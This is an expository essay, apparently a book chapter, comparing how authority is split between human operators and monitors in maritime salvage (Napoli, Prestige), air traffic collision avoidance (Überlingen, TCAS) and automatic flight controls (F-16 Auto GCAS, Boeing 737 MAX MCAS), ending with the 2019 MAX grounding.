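Middleton still held the post on 18 January 2007, when the British-registered container ship MSC Napoli met waves of up to nine metres in the English Channel. At about 11:05 its hull failed near the engine room. The master quickly decided to abandon ship, and two Royal Navy helicopters picked up all 26 people from the lifeboat. The Napoli drifted with about 2,300 containers and some 3,500 tonnes of fuel oil on board.

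British and French authorities agreed to have the ship towed to Portland, a sheltered harbour on the English south coast, and French tugs began towing it. Its condition worsened as it neared the coast, and it looked likely to break up or sink before reaching Portland. On 20 January Middleton had the tugs ground it in Branscombe Bay, on the western side of Lyme Bay. In shallow water the hull could rest on the seabed without going under completely, and salvors could still reach the fuel.

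The beach was part of a World Heritage coast, and the decision caused damage there that the original plan was meant to prevent. The ship listed after grounding, and more than a hundred containers went overboard. Crowds carried off motorcycles and other cargo. A few hundred tonnes of oil escaped and killed seabirds. But salvors pumped out most of the fuel within weeks and removed the wreck in pieces over the next two and a half years.

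The Napoli was an easier case than most because there was no master left to overrule. Middleton could also change the destination when new evidence about the hull emerged during the tow. Under a fixed rule such as "take damaged ships to port", the ship might have been lost in deeper water. A power limited to stopping would have been useless because the ship was already adrift.

### Prestige, 2002

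Four years earlier, Spain had sent a damaged ship away from the coast. On 13 November 2002 the tanker Prestige, a 26-year-old single-hulled ship registered in the Bahamas, was carrying about 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil through a storm off Cape Finisterre in north-west Spain when its starboard side opened and it heeled over by about 25 degrees. Helicopters took off 24 of the 27 crew. The master, Apostolos Mangouras, stayed with two officers and flooded tanks on the port side, which brought the ship nearly upright but put more strain on the hull.

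The Spanish authorities told the captain of the Prestige to take a tow from a nearby tug. He said he needed the owners' agreement and didn't accept for some hours. Several attempts to attach a line then failed because of the weather. By the morning of 14 November the ship had drifted to within a few miles of the coast. Spain put an inspector on board to get the engine running again, and the ship headed out to sea accompanied by tugs.

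On 15 November the last people left the ship, and police arrested Mangouras when he came ashore. The Dutch salvage company Smit asked for a sheltered place where it could transfer the oil to another tanker. Spain refused and insisted that the ship keep well away from its coast. The tow eventually turned south, but Portugal also refused to accept the ship. On 19 November the Prestige broke in two and sank in water about 3,500 metres deep, about 250 kilometres from land. About 63,000 tonnes of oil escaped in all, and it reached the shores of Spain, Portugal and France.

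| | MSC Napoli | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Hull failure | 18 January 2007 | 13 November 2002 |
| Oil on board | About 3,500 tonnes | About 77,000 tonnes |
| Order | To port, then onto a beach | Out to sea |
| Outcome | Aground on 20 January | Sunk on 19 November |
| Oil lost | A few hundred tonnes | About 63,000 tonnes |

### Would shelter have limited the spill?

The Spanish officials feared that the Prestige would break up or run aground on its way into a port or estuary in bad weather, and spill its whole cargo of fuel at once among some of Europe's richest fishing and shellfish grounds. Ten years earlier, the tanker Aegean Sea had grounded and burned outside A Coruña, the main port on that coast. The officials also expected the fuel to solidify in the cold, deep ocean, but the wreck kept leaking.

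Smit and other critics of the decision thought sheltered water would have given the ship its best chance. Salvors could have emptied the tanks there. Even if the hull had failed, the oil would have fouled one bay, where booms and skimmers could work, instead of the coasts of three countries. The ship stayed afloat in open water for six days after the first damage, which is decent evidence that it could have survived a much shorter tow to shelter. It doesn't show whether the tugs could have got the ship safely through an entrance in that weather.

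The Napoli supports the critics less than it first appears to. Spain faced about twenty-two times as much oil, so the worst outcome close to shore was far worse. The Sea Empress shows how badly an attempt to bring a loaded tanker into shelter can go. It was also carrying a light crude that disperses easily, and the wind helped to blow the oil out to sea. According to Johnson and Butt, only 5 to 7 per cent of it reached the coast as oil. Heavy fuel oil is much more persistent.

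Letting the salvors try for shelter was probably the better choice, at least once they had inspected the ship and asked for it. Sending the ship away made a spill near the coast less likely but gave nobody a good way to stop the hull from getting worse. Spain's plan to tow it out into the Atlantic could end well only if the weather eased and the hull held, or if another country agreed to take the ship.

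A provincial court in A Coruña was more sympathetic to the government. In November 2013 it described the decision to send the ship away as debatable but prudent, and it acquitted the former head of Spain's merchant marine directorate, the one official on trial. The court convicted Mangouras of disobedience for delaying the tow but acquitted him of the environmental charges. In 2016 the Supreme Court found him guilty of recklessly damaging the environment and sentenced him to two years in prison. He had spent 83 days in custody before his insurers paid bail of three million euros.

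### Interests, knowledge and blame

Spain was not neutral, even though it had no stake in the shipowner's profits. If a ship in distress comes in, it threatens one stretch of coast, and the people who live there know whom to blame. Sending it away spreads the danger over several coasts and perhaps onto other countries. Governments had commonly refused damaged ships long before the Prestige. Comité Maritime International traces the practice to fear of pollution after the tanker disasters that followed the growth of the oil trade in the sixties, including the Amoco Cadiz. Each refusal could be sensible for that government's own coast, but together they could leave the ship with nowhere to go.

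Donaldson's remedy of keeping ministers out of the decision deals with part of this problem. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's plan puts the Representative in charge of granting or denying refuge in Britain, with the power to override a harbour master who doesn't want the ship. The plan notes that bringing a ship into shelter may move the pollution to a place that would otherwise have escaped it. But the Representative still serves the British public interest, so a French or Irish beach counts for less than it would in an impartial calculation. The duty to consult neighbouring states under the 1969 convention helps a little, since they at least hear about the intended action.

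The state also has to rely on others for information about the ship. The master knows how it is loaded and which tanks he has flooded. When the Prestige was drifting towards the coast, the authorities had to fly in an inspector before they could start its engine, and critics later argued that running the engine and driving the ship into the swell made the damage worse. Choosing a route for a cracked tanker means predicting how it will behave in the sea for days, and the salvors who asked for shelter were better placed than officials ashore to judge the hull.

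But the master isn't always the better judge. Mangouras was dealing with a storm, a badly damaged ship and absent owners, and he delayed over the tow while the ship drifted towards land. A rule that always deferred to the person on board would have stopped anyone from correcting that mistake. The British arrangement is meant to combine the two kinds of knowledge. The salvors or the master normally keep working to their own plan, and the Representative steps in only if the plan or the people look inadequate. If the owners fail to appoint a salvor, the Representative can first warn them that intervention will follow.

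Mangouras's trial exposed a different fault, which is that a master can remain liable after the state takes over. Much of the oil escaped after Spain had begun deciding where the ship should go, yet the master received the heaviest criminal penalty. The Supreme Court had grounds for blaming him, since he had taken an old and defective ship to sea. But a master who expects to be blamed for whatever happens after he gives way to the state will want to call his owners and lawyers before he accepts a tow line, just when the state most needs a quick answer.

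British law has a milder version of the same problem. A salvor or harbour master who follows a direction may have to let some oil into coastal waters to prevent a larger spill, and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency accepts that they could be prosecuted for this under environmental rules. If they disobey, they could be prosecuted under the Merchant Shipping Act instead. The environmental rules include an emergency defence for acts done to avoid danger to human health, but it may not cover a decision made to save a beach. Donaldson asked for clearer protection in 1999, and Johnson and Butt still listed the matter as unresolved in 2006.

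The agency says that prosecuting someone for obeying the Representative would rarely, if ever, be in the public interest, but that a legal indemnity is unlikely to be available. So a harbour master who is ordered to let in a leaking tanker must decide whether to obey without a guarantee against prosecution.

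## The Überlingen collision and conflicting commands in the air

After the Sea Empress, Lord Donaldson wanted a single person to make the decisions about a ship in danger. An airline pilot, by contrast, has two monitors, a controller on the ground and an onboard computer that detects other aircraft, and can receive instructions to climb or descend from either. On 1 July 2002, a Russian crew near Überlingen, a town on Lake Constance in southern Germany, received opposite instructions from the two. They followed the controller's, the crew of a nearby cargo plane followed their own computer's, and the two aircraft collided.

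### The controller and the computer

Air traffic controllers follow aircraft on radar and keep them a set distance apart. A controller's clearance permits an aircraft to fly a particular route at a particular height, and the pilot must keep to it except in an emergency. Controllers therefore have the steering authority that shore stations lack, and they routinely tell pilots to turn, climb or descend. An airliner responds to such orders much faster than a large ship, and it can't stop while people discuss what to do. The captain still has final responsibility for the flight.

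The onboard computer is part of the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), the last safeguard when the controller has missed something. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), on the Überlingen collision, by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), explains that TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance, direction and height. Every second, it recalculates the time left until the closest approach.

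Above 20,000 feet, TCAS gives a traffic advisory when 48 seconds remain. The pilots hear "traffic, traffic" and should look for the other aircraft, but they shouldn't manoeuvre on this warning alone. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft are still going to pass too close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, normally at 1,500 feet per minute. If both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The required rate can rise to 2,500 feet per minute if the gap isn't opening fast enough.

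The pilot normally flies the manoeuvre by hand. TCAS has steering authority, but only up or down and usually for less than a minute. Stop authority would be useless because an airliner can't halt in the air. The handover back is also clear, because the crew return promptly to the controller's clearance when they hear "clear of conflict".

### One controller in Zurich

Germany had delegated control of the airspace around Überlingen to Swiss controllers in Zurich. Two were on the night shift, but at about 23:15 local time one went to rest in a lounge, a practice managers had tolerated for years when traffic was light. The other stayed in the control room with an assistant who was not qualified to direct aircraft.

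Technicians were reorganising the centre's airspace sectors that night. Their work put the radar display into a fallback mode that gave no visual warning of conflicts, and it cut the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres. A delayed Airbus then arrived for nearby Friedrichshafen airport, and the controller had to move between two workstations to handle it on a separate frequency. He tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen, but the backup telephone system had a fault.

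The investigation's appendices, BFU's *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, include the centre's rules for leaving one controller on duty. The rules required working communications and a working visual conflict warning, and the centre had neither. An audible warning went off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

Controllers at a neighbouring German centre in Karlsruhe were alerted to the danger by their own warning system 128 seconds before the collision, and they tried eleven times to reach Zurich by telephone. They could have broadcast a warning to both crews on the international emergency frequency. But the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own area, and they couldn't reach him. BFU could not establish whether either crew was listening to that frequency, so a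 broadcast might have achieved nothing.

The Karlsruhe rule made sense, because two control centres giving orders to the same aircraft could easily cause an accident. But it needed an exception for when the other centre's controller didn't answer. A general warning about crossing traffic, with no order to climb or descend, would have been unlikely to contradict Zurich's instructions.

### The last fifty seconds

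The freighter was a Boeing 757 with two pilots, flying north from Italy to Brussels. The Russian aircraft was a Tupolev Tu-154 flying west from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. Both were at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed almost at right angles. The Tupolev's crew had seen the freighter on their TCAS display and had been discussing it for more than a minute and a half when the first warning came.

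| Seconds left | Boeing | Tupolev | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 43 | | | Controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend, descend" | TCAS: "climb, climb". The pilot is pushing the nose down | |
| 33 | Crew has begun to descend | Copilot points out the climb advisory. Captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
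| 30 | | Pilot pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops steepening | |
| 29 | | | Controller repeats the order, which the crew then acknowledges |
| 27 | | Pilot pushes the nose down again | |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | | |
| 13 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | | Controller does not hear the report |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb". Copilot again points this out | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

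All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The controller's order reached the Tupolev seven seconds before the resolution advisory, so the crew had already started to comply when TCAS told them to climb. The copilot who objected was sitting behind the pilots and had no official role on the flight. His objection may have had some effect, because the pilot pulled back three seconds later. The controller then repeated the order because nobody had acknowledged it. He had no way of knowing about the TCAS advisories, since the equipment to send them automatically to the ground was not in use.

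He also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. In its dissenting statement to the investigation, Russia argued that this error and the controller's report that the traffic was at 36,000 feet made it impossible for the crew to follow the advisory. They were already at about 35,500 feet, and a climb would have seemed to take them towards the aircraft he was describing. That makes their choice easier to understand, but the pilot had resumed the descent before the controller finished describing the traffic.

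Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision, because they were on the same frequency and could hear the Tupolev being ordered to descend. They would have had to recognise that the order concerned the aircraft on their display and then abandon their own advisory, all within seconds and while their copilot was returning from the lavatory.

### Why following one advisory was worse than following neither

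Suppose two aircraft start at the same height, and any aircraft that manoeuvres climbs or descends at speed *v* for *t* seconds. The vertical gap between them is then 2*vt* if one climbs and the other descends, *vt* if one manoeuvres and the other stays level, and zero if both descend.

At 1,500 feet per minute, an aircraft climbs or descends 750 feet in 30 seconds. If both crews follow their advisories for that long, the vertical gap is 1,500 feet. If one crew ignores its advisory, the gap is 750 feet, and if it does the opposite, there may be no gap. At Überlingen, the heights of the two aircraft stored in the Tupolev's TCAS computer after the advisories never differed by more than one recording step of 128 feet.

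Either monitor would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it alone. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the original TCAS advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had obeyed them. Without TCAS, the Boeing would presumably have stayed at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev was at 34,890 feet when their paths crossed, so it would have passed about 1,100 feet below.

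This problem arises when two monitors can each steer a system, because their orders may be safe separately but fatal together. Monitors that can only halt the system may stop it too often, but their orders do not conflict. If two monitors have binding authority to steer, there must therefore be a rule for which one prevails.

Better software could also have helped. The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse an advisory in some situations, but it didn't do so here. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident, and Eurocontrol found that it would have triggered a reversal. The Boeing's crew could then have stopped descending and climbed clear. Such a reversal responds to the other aircraft's actual movement instead of relying on both crews to obey the original advisories.

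### The near miss off Japan

A similar conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster seventeen months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing from Tokyo while one of the airline's DC-10s was cruising at 37,000 feet. *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in Eurocontrol's ACAS II Bulletin, describes how a controller cleared the 747 to 39,000 feet without realising that their paths would cross. The controller then told the 747 to descend, at the same moment that TCAS instructed it to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

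The DC-10's crew followed TCAS. The 747's captain followed the controller, partly because he could see the DC-10 and thought descending would take him clear of it. He also assumed that the controller had considered the whole traffic situation. But according to Fullbrook (2002), reporting the Japanese findings, a busy trainee had given the instruction to the wrong aircraft.

The two aircraft descended towards each other at similar rates. At the last moment the DC-10's pilots pulled up and the 747's crew dived more steeply. The 747 passed an estimated 130 feet below the DC-10 according to Eurocontrol, or about 33 feet according to Fullbrook. The dive injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously, but all 677 people on the two aircraft survived. If the 747 had followed its original advisory, it would have been at about 37,800 feet at the closest approach, while the DC-10 was descending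 below 37,000 feet.

The 747 captain had understandable reasons for his decision. He could see the other aircraft, and he had an order from the controller responsible for keeping them apart. But the investigators concluded that pilots at high speed and high altitude can hardly ever judge another aircraft's movement correctly by eye until it is very close. So the usual argument for leaving a decision to the person on the spot, that they can see what is happening, is weak here.

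### Rules that pointed both ways

Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission completed its report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision. It asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, to state explicitly that pilots should comply with resolution advisories and to explain the danger of doing the opposite.

The existing rules were scattered across several documents and differed on whether pilots should put TCAS ahead of the controller. One ICAO text said pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory, but another said nothing in its TCAS procedures should prevent captains from using their "best judgement and full authority". European training guidance told pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller. The Tupolev's flight manual described looking out of the window and carrying out controllers'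 instructions as the most important protection against collision, with TCAS as an additional aid. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow an advisory that contradicted a clearance.

Engineers call a system a backup because it acts after the first protection has failed, and it may then need to overrule that protection. A crew could easily take the word to mean "lower authority". Flight International quotes the German investigators' view that the TCAS design "provides only one procedure" after a resolution advisory, which is to follow it.

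ICAO did have a sensible rule that moved responsibility along with authority. Once an aircraft left its clearance to follow an advisory, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. Once the crew reported the manoeuvre, the controller was not to try to change the aircraft's path until they reported returning to the clearance. But the controller had to know about the advisory. The Tupolev's crew never mentioned theirs, and the Zurich controller didn't hear the Boeing's report.

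On 1 October 2002, the German investigators asked ICAO for a clearer rule (Johnson, *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, 2004). ICAO amended its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow the resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre. They may refuse if following it would clearly endanger the aircraft, for example by flying it into high ground, but they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

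### Why the computer comes first

TCAS had more current information than the controller. The radar picture in Zurich refreshed every twelve seconds, and in that time the two aircraft came about 2.4 nautical miles closer together. TCAS recalculated the danger every second. A controller could therefore give an order that made sense on the radar screen but was already wrong because the aircraft had moved since the last refresh.

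TCAS also gave both crews compatible instructions at the same moment. The Zurich controller's first message went only to the Tupolev and took almost eight seconds to say, with fewer than forty-five seconds left before the collision. Giving the Boeing a matching instruction would have taken several more seconds.

The controller does have a wider view than TCAS, which can track only aircraft with working transponders and can't weigh the storms, distant traffic and closed airspace that a controller considers when planning a route. That knowledge matters a great deal ten minutes before two aircraft meet, but with half a minute left, the pilots mainly need to know which of them will climb. The rule therefore divides authority by time as well as by knowledge, and the controller directs the flight before and after the emergency.

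A ship's master can refuse a shore station's instruction for safety reasons, and other ships may be able to adapt to the refusal. A pilot has a weaker case for refusing. The other crew is already moving on the assumption that both will comply, so a pilot who follows their own judgement, even a reasonable one, can put the two aircraft back on a collision course.

### What pilots have done since 2003

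The new rule did not always stop pilots from obeying controllers over TCAS. On 10 June 2011 a small business jet was climbing out of Zurich as an Airbus A319 descended towards it. According to the aviation news site FlightGlobal, both crews at first followed their resolution advisories. The controller handling the jet then told it to descend. Its pilots had followed the TCAS advisory to climb for 14 seconds, but they then descended, although the advisory remained in force for another 18 seconds. At their closest, the aircraft were 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically.

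Unlike the crew at Überlingen, these pilots were already doing the right thing when the controller spoke. A clear international rule, more than seven years old, also required them to continue. But pilots obey controllers many times on every flight and rarely receive a resolution advisory, so a rule that the advisory takes precedence has to overcome that habit within seconds. The German investigators had recommended sending advisories automatically to controllers' screens, which would give controllers a reason to stay silent.

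Larger samples are also worrying. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to measure how pilots responded to advisories. *What's Going On Up There?*, their summary of nine million flight hours, classed only 38 per cent of advisories as followed. In 58 per cent of cases, crews either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, and its counterpart for pilots, puts the opposite manoeuvres alone at 34 per cent.

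If those rates applied independently to both crews in an encounter, both would follow their advisories in about 14 per cent of cases (0.38²). In about 26 per cent, one crew would follow while the other did the opposite (2 × 0.38 × 0.34), as at Überlingen. These figures overstate the danger, because most advisories do not involve aircraft that would otherwise collide, and a crew may start late or in the wrong direction and then correct itself. Eurocontrol found markedly better compliance 12 seconds after the advisory, although crews were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

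Compliance rates also depend heavily on how researchers measure compliance. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots complied for 96.6 per cent of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68 per cent of runs. Many failures in the radar data may likewise be slow or weak responses. FlightGlobal reports that about half the pilots told to climb or descend did not reach the required rate. Eurocontrol acknowledged that its study could not directly establish whether poor responses made flying less safe. The study also didn't investigate why pilots failed to comply, so it can't show how often a controller's contrary order was the reason.

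Some crews couldn't receive a resolution advisory. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* counted an average of 50 aircraft a day flying with TCAS set to give only traffic warnings. A cockpit switch allows this, so the operator can turn a binding monitor into an advisory one before any danger arises.

Manufacturers have tried to remove the need for pilots to react to an advisory themselves. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory or guides a pilot flying by hand. According to *risks from in flight pilot error persist*, the A380 and A350 can begin the climb or descent without any action by the pilot, partly because Airbus worried that crews would react slowly or incorrectly. The pilot can still disconnect the autopilot, unlike with some systems that counteract the pilot's control inputs.

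Automatic flight should deal with hesitation and weak responses, and it would probably have kept the business jet climbing in 2011 unless its pilots had deliberately intervened. In an experiment, Pritchett and Fleming found that an automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance during crossing climbs, in which an aircraft must climb through the other's height. This manoeuvre can look wrong to pilots because it first closes the vertical gap, so they may be tempted to take over. Changes to the traffic display made no significant difference in the same study, but a training programme was effective.

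## Automatic systems that take the controls from pilots

TCAS normally tells pilots to climb or descend and leaves the flying to them, but some other aircraft systems move the controls themselves. One in the US Air Force's F-16 fighters pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, and has saved at least thirteen pilots. Another, in the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, kept pushing the nose down because of a bad sensor reading, and 346 people died in two crashes. Regulators grounded the whole fleet after the second crash.

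### Pulling up an F-16

In May 2016 a student pilot fainted in a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up". His instructor, flying nearby, ordered him three times by radio to recover. At about the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

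The student's two advisory monitors could not help him because he was unconscious. Warnings had also failed pilots who were awake. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), who designed the system, explain in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that a warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react and then manoeuvre. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so early warnings were frequently wrong, and pilots learned to ignore them. Others missed the warnings because they were overloaded or disoriented. Neither more training nor more flying experience reduced the accidents.

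Suppose the pilot needs three seconds to react and the aircraft needs four seconds to pull out. A useful warning must come at least seven seconds before impact, when a pilot who is flying low deliberately may still be planning to pull up. An automatic system can wait until four seconds remain, and by then a pilot who meant to pull up would probably have started. Because the system doesn't have to wait for a human response, it can decide later, on better evidence. Giving a monitor more authority can therefore reduce both false alarms and missed hazards in this case, although it usually reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms.

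### How Auto GCAS decides

The system uses satellite positioning and other navigation data to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map. It then scans the part of the map ahead of the aircraft, usually in a fan shape that bends in the direction of any turn. It divides this area into strips and keeps the highest point in each to build a simple side view of the ground along the flight path. An early version from the 1980s relied on a radar altimeter, which measured only the height above the ground directly below and couldn't detect a mountain ahead.

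Next, the system calculates the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now. The recovery is always the same, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. If any part of that path comes within a safety margin of the terrain profile, the system takes over. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues give a general definition of safety for systems like this. Let *A* be the set of states in which the aircraft is clear of the ground, and let φ(*t*; *x*) be its state after *t* seconds of the recovery manoeuvre, starting from state *x*. The safe states are

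*S* = {*x* : φ(*t*; *x*) is in *A* for every *t* ≥ 0}.

A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is in *A*, since it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't in *S*, since braking can no longer stop it in time. The pilot may do anything inside *S*, and the system acts near its edge. The system only has to check whether its own recovery would still work, which is much easier than working out what the pilot intends or judging whether the pilot is flying well. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article, reports that the test programme finished in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

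The designers still had to choose how late the system should act. They measured this by "time available", which is how long a recovery can be delayed before it would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time available than that counts as free of nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft was falling at more than 900 feet per second, a rate at which it would lose over 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

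Some newer filters adjust the pilot's commands gradually instead of switching to a fixed manoeuvre. They calculate which commands would keep the aircraft safe and pick the one closest to what the pilot asked for. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes installing such filters on an experimental F-16. These filters interfere less but need more computation, and a pilot may find a slightly altered command harder to recognise than a sudden roll and pull.

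### Preventing collisions comes third

Auto GCAS has three main requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. So if acting might damage the aircraft or disrupt the pilot's mission, the system must stay inactive, even if that means failing to prevent a collision.

The first rule keeps the system from acting during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when one of its supporting components has failed. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces open-source versions for other aircraft, explains that if a failure leaves the system unable to verify which way up the aircraft is, its "recovery" might pull the aircraft into the ground. An unconscious pilot in an aircraft with a broken sensor therefore gets no protection. The designers accepted this because a system that acted anyway could kill a pilot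 who was flying well.

The second rule keeps the system inactive during landings and lets the pilot interrupt a recovery, start one manually or turn the system off. The system also has a setting for very low flying, with thinner safety margins and less protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots to trust the system. The manoeuvre itself, rolling level and pulling up, also helped because pilots learn it in training.

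Auto GCAS is a limited kind of override because the pilot can cancel it. It can act without the pilot's consent and negate the pilot's stick inputs, but a conscious pilot can still take back control, so it would not stop one who wanted to crash. In practice it overrides pilots who are unconscious, disoriented or unaware of the ground, and few of them would object if they understood their situation.

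The system entered service in late 2014, and by May 2016 the Air Force had counted four saves. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) puts the total at 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. These cases are more convincing than most claims about prevented accidents because there are cockpit recordings, and an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has few other ways to survive. The FAA VAIL Project claims that F-16s with the system had no accidents of this kind in more than eight years.

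According to Shapiro, a version of the system already worked in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so it could not give accident rates. When he included those hours, he found that most deaths in fighters and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated.

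Adding a second automatic monitor brings back the problem of conflicting commands. Engineers have built a similar system that chooses among nine manoeuvres to prevent fighters from colliding with each other. Near the ground, the best way to avoid another aircraft may be to dive. An integrated system can rule out any escape that would hit the ground, but it costs more and takes longer to build. Separate systems are easier to test, but they need a way to choose between conflicting commands. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, even if this breaks a less important limit, such as the boundary of a no-fly zone.

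### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the engine housings produced lift and made the control column too easy to pull back. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. It tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down, and operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

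Boeing first intended MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. That version activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, it dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at a time. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one of them on any given flight.

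The pilots could stop an MCAS command with the electric trim switches on the control column, which also move the tail. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again. Each new command could move the tail another 2.5 degrees, so about two commands without a response from the pilots could bring it close to its nose-down limit. Pulling the column back, which interrupts nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not interrupt MCAS. The remaining option was to disconnect all electric trim with two cutout switches and then turn a wheel by hand to move the tail.

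Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It reasoned that a malfunction would look like a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the tail keeps moving by itself, and that pilots already knew to respond with the cutout switches. It also wanted pilots of earlier 737s to move to the MAX without simulator training. In a January 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about how MCAS worked.

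On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A stall warning shook the captain's control column, and his speed and altitude displays disagreed with the copilot's. MCAS, an automatic flight control system, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain trimmed it back up more than twenty times. He then handed the controls to the copilot, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

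A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. They used the cutout switches and reached Jakarta, with help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. Their flight is the best evidence for Boeing's view that pilots had an adequate way to regain control. But a runaway stabiliser normally moves continuously, while MCAS stopped and restarted, and the other alarms gave pilots several problems to diagnose at once. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unintended MCAS command without simulating all those alarms.

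After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the runaway stabiliser procedure, and Boeing told airlines that MCAS existed. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, and one of its sensors failed almost immediately. This crew did use the cutout switches, but the engines were still at take-off power, and at high speed the air pressing on the tail made the hand wheel too hard to turn. The crew switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The NTSB later argued that the crew's handling of the trim and engine power was among the causes. That may be right, but a procedure that works only at moderate speed is a weak safeguard against a system that repeatedly pushes the aircraft into a dive.

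| | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Navigation data, a terrain map and a predicted flight path, with checks for failures | One angle-of-attack sensor |
| Response to a sensor fault | Stays inactive if it detects the fault | Treats the reading as correct |
| Persistence | One recovery, until the aircraft will clear the ground | Repeats while the reading stays high |
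| Disclosure | Training and a cockpit display | Absent from pilots' manuals |
| How the pilot regains control | Interrupt the recovery or turn the system off | Hold off each command with trim, or cut the electric trim and turn a wheel |

The most serious flaw in MCAS seems to be that it repeated its command each time the pilots corrected it. A single false command of 2.5 degrees would have surprised the pilots, but they could have trimmed it out and carried on. Its design took no account of their corrections, even though an experienced captain reversing the same command twenty times is strong evidence that the sensor is wrong.

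Boeing also classed MCAS as a handling aid, not as a system that overrode pilots. It was meant to make the control column feel right in flight conditions that airline pilots rarely reach. The designers of Auto GCAS knew they were taking control from the pilot and spent decades worrying about false alarms. MCAS had comparable power over the flight path, but because Boeing saw it as a handling aid, it assumed that pilots would correct the system's mistakes within seconds.

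### Stopping the whole fleet

A country's aviation regulator can forbid airlines to fly an aircraft type, even if the airlines or the manufacturer object. An airliner is easy to put in a safe state because it is already parked on the ground most nights. Regulators deciding whether to ground the Boeing 737 MAX therefore had a much simpler decision than an air traffic controller with two aircraft in the air. Some airlines, including Ethiopian Airlines, stopped flying the MAX on their own, but most waited for an order.

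| Date in March 2019 | Regulator | Decision | Evidence it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | China | Grounds the aircraft at Chinese airlines | Two newly delivered aircraft of one type lost soon after take-off |
| 12 | European Union | Suspends flights | The two accidents may have similar causes |
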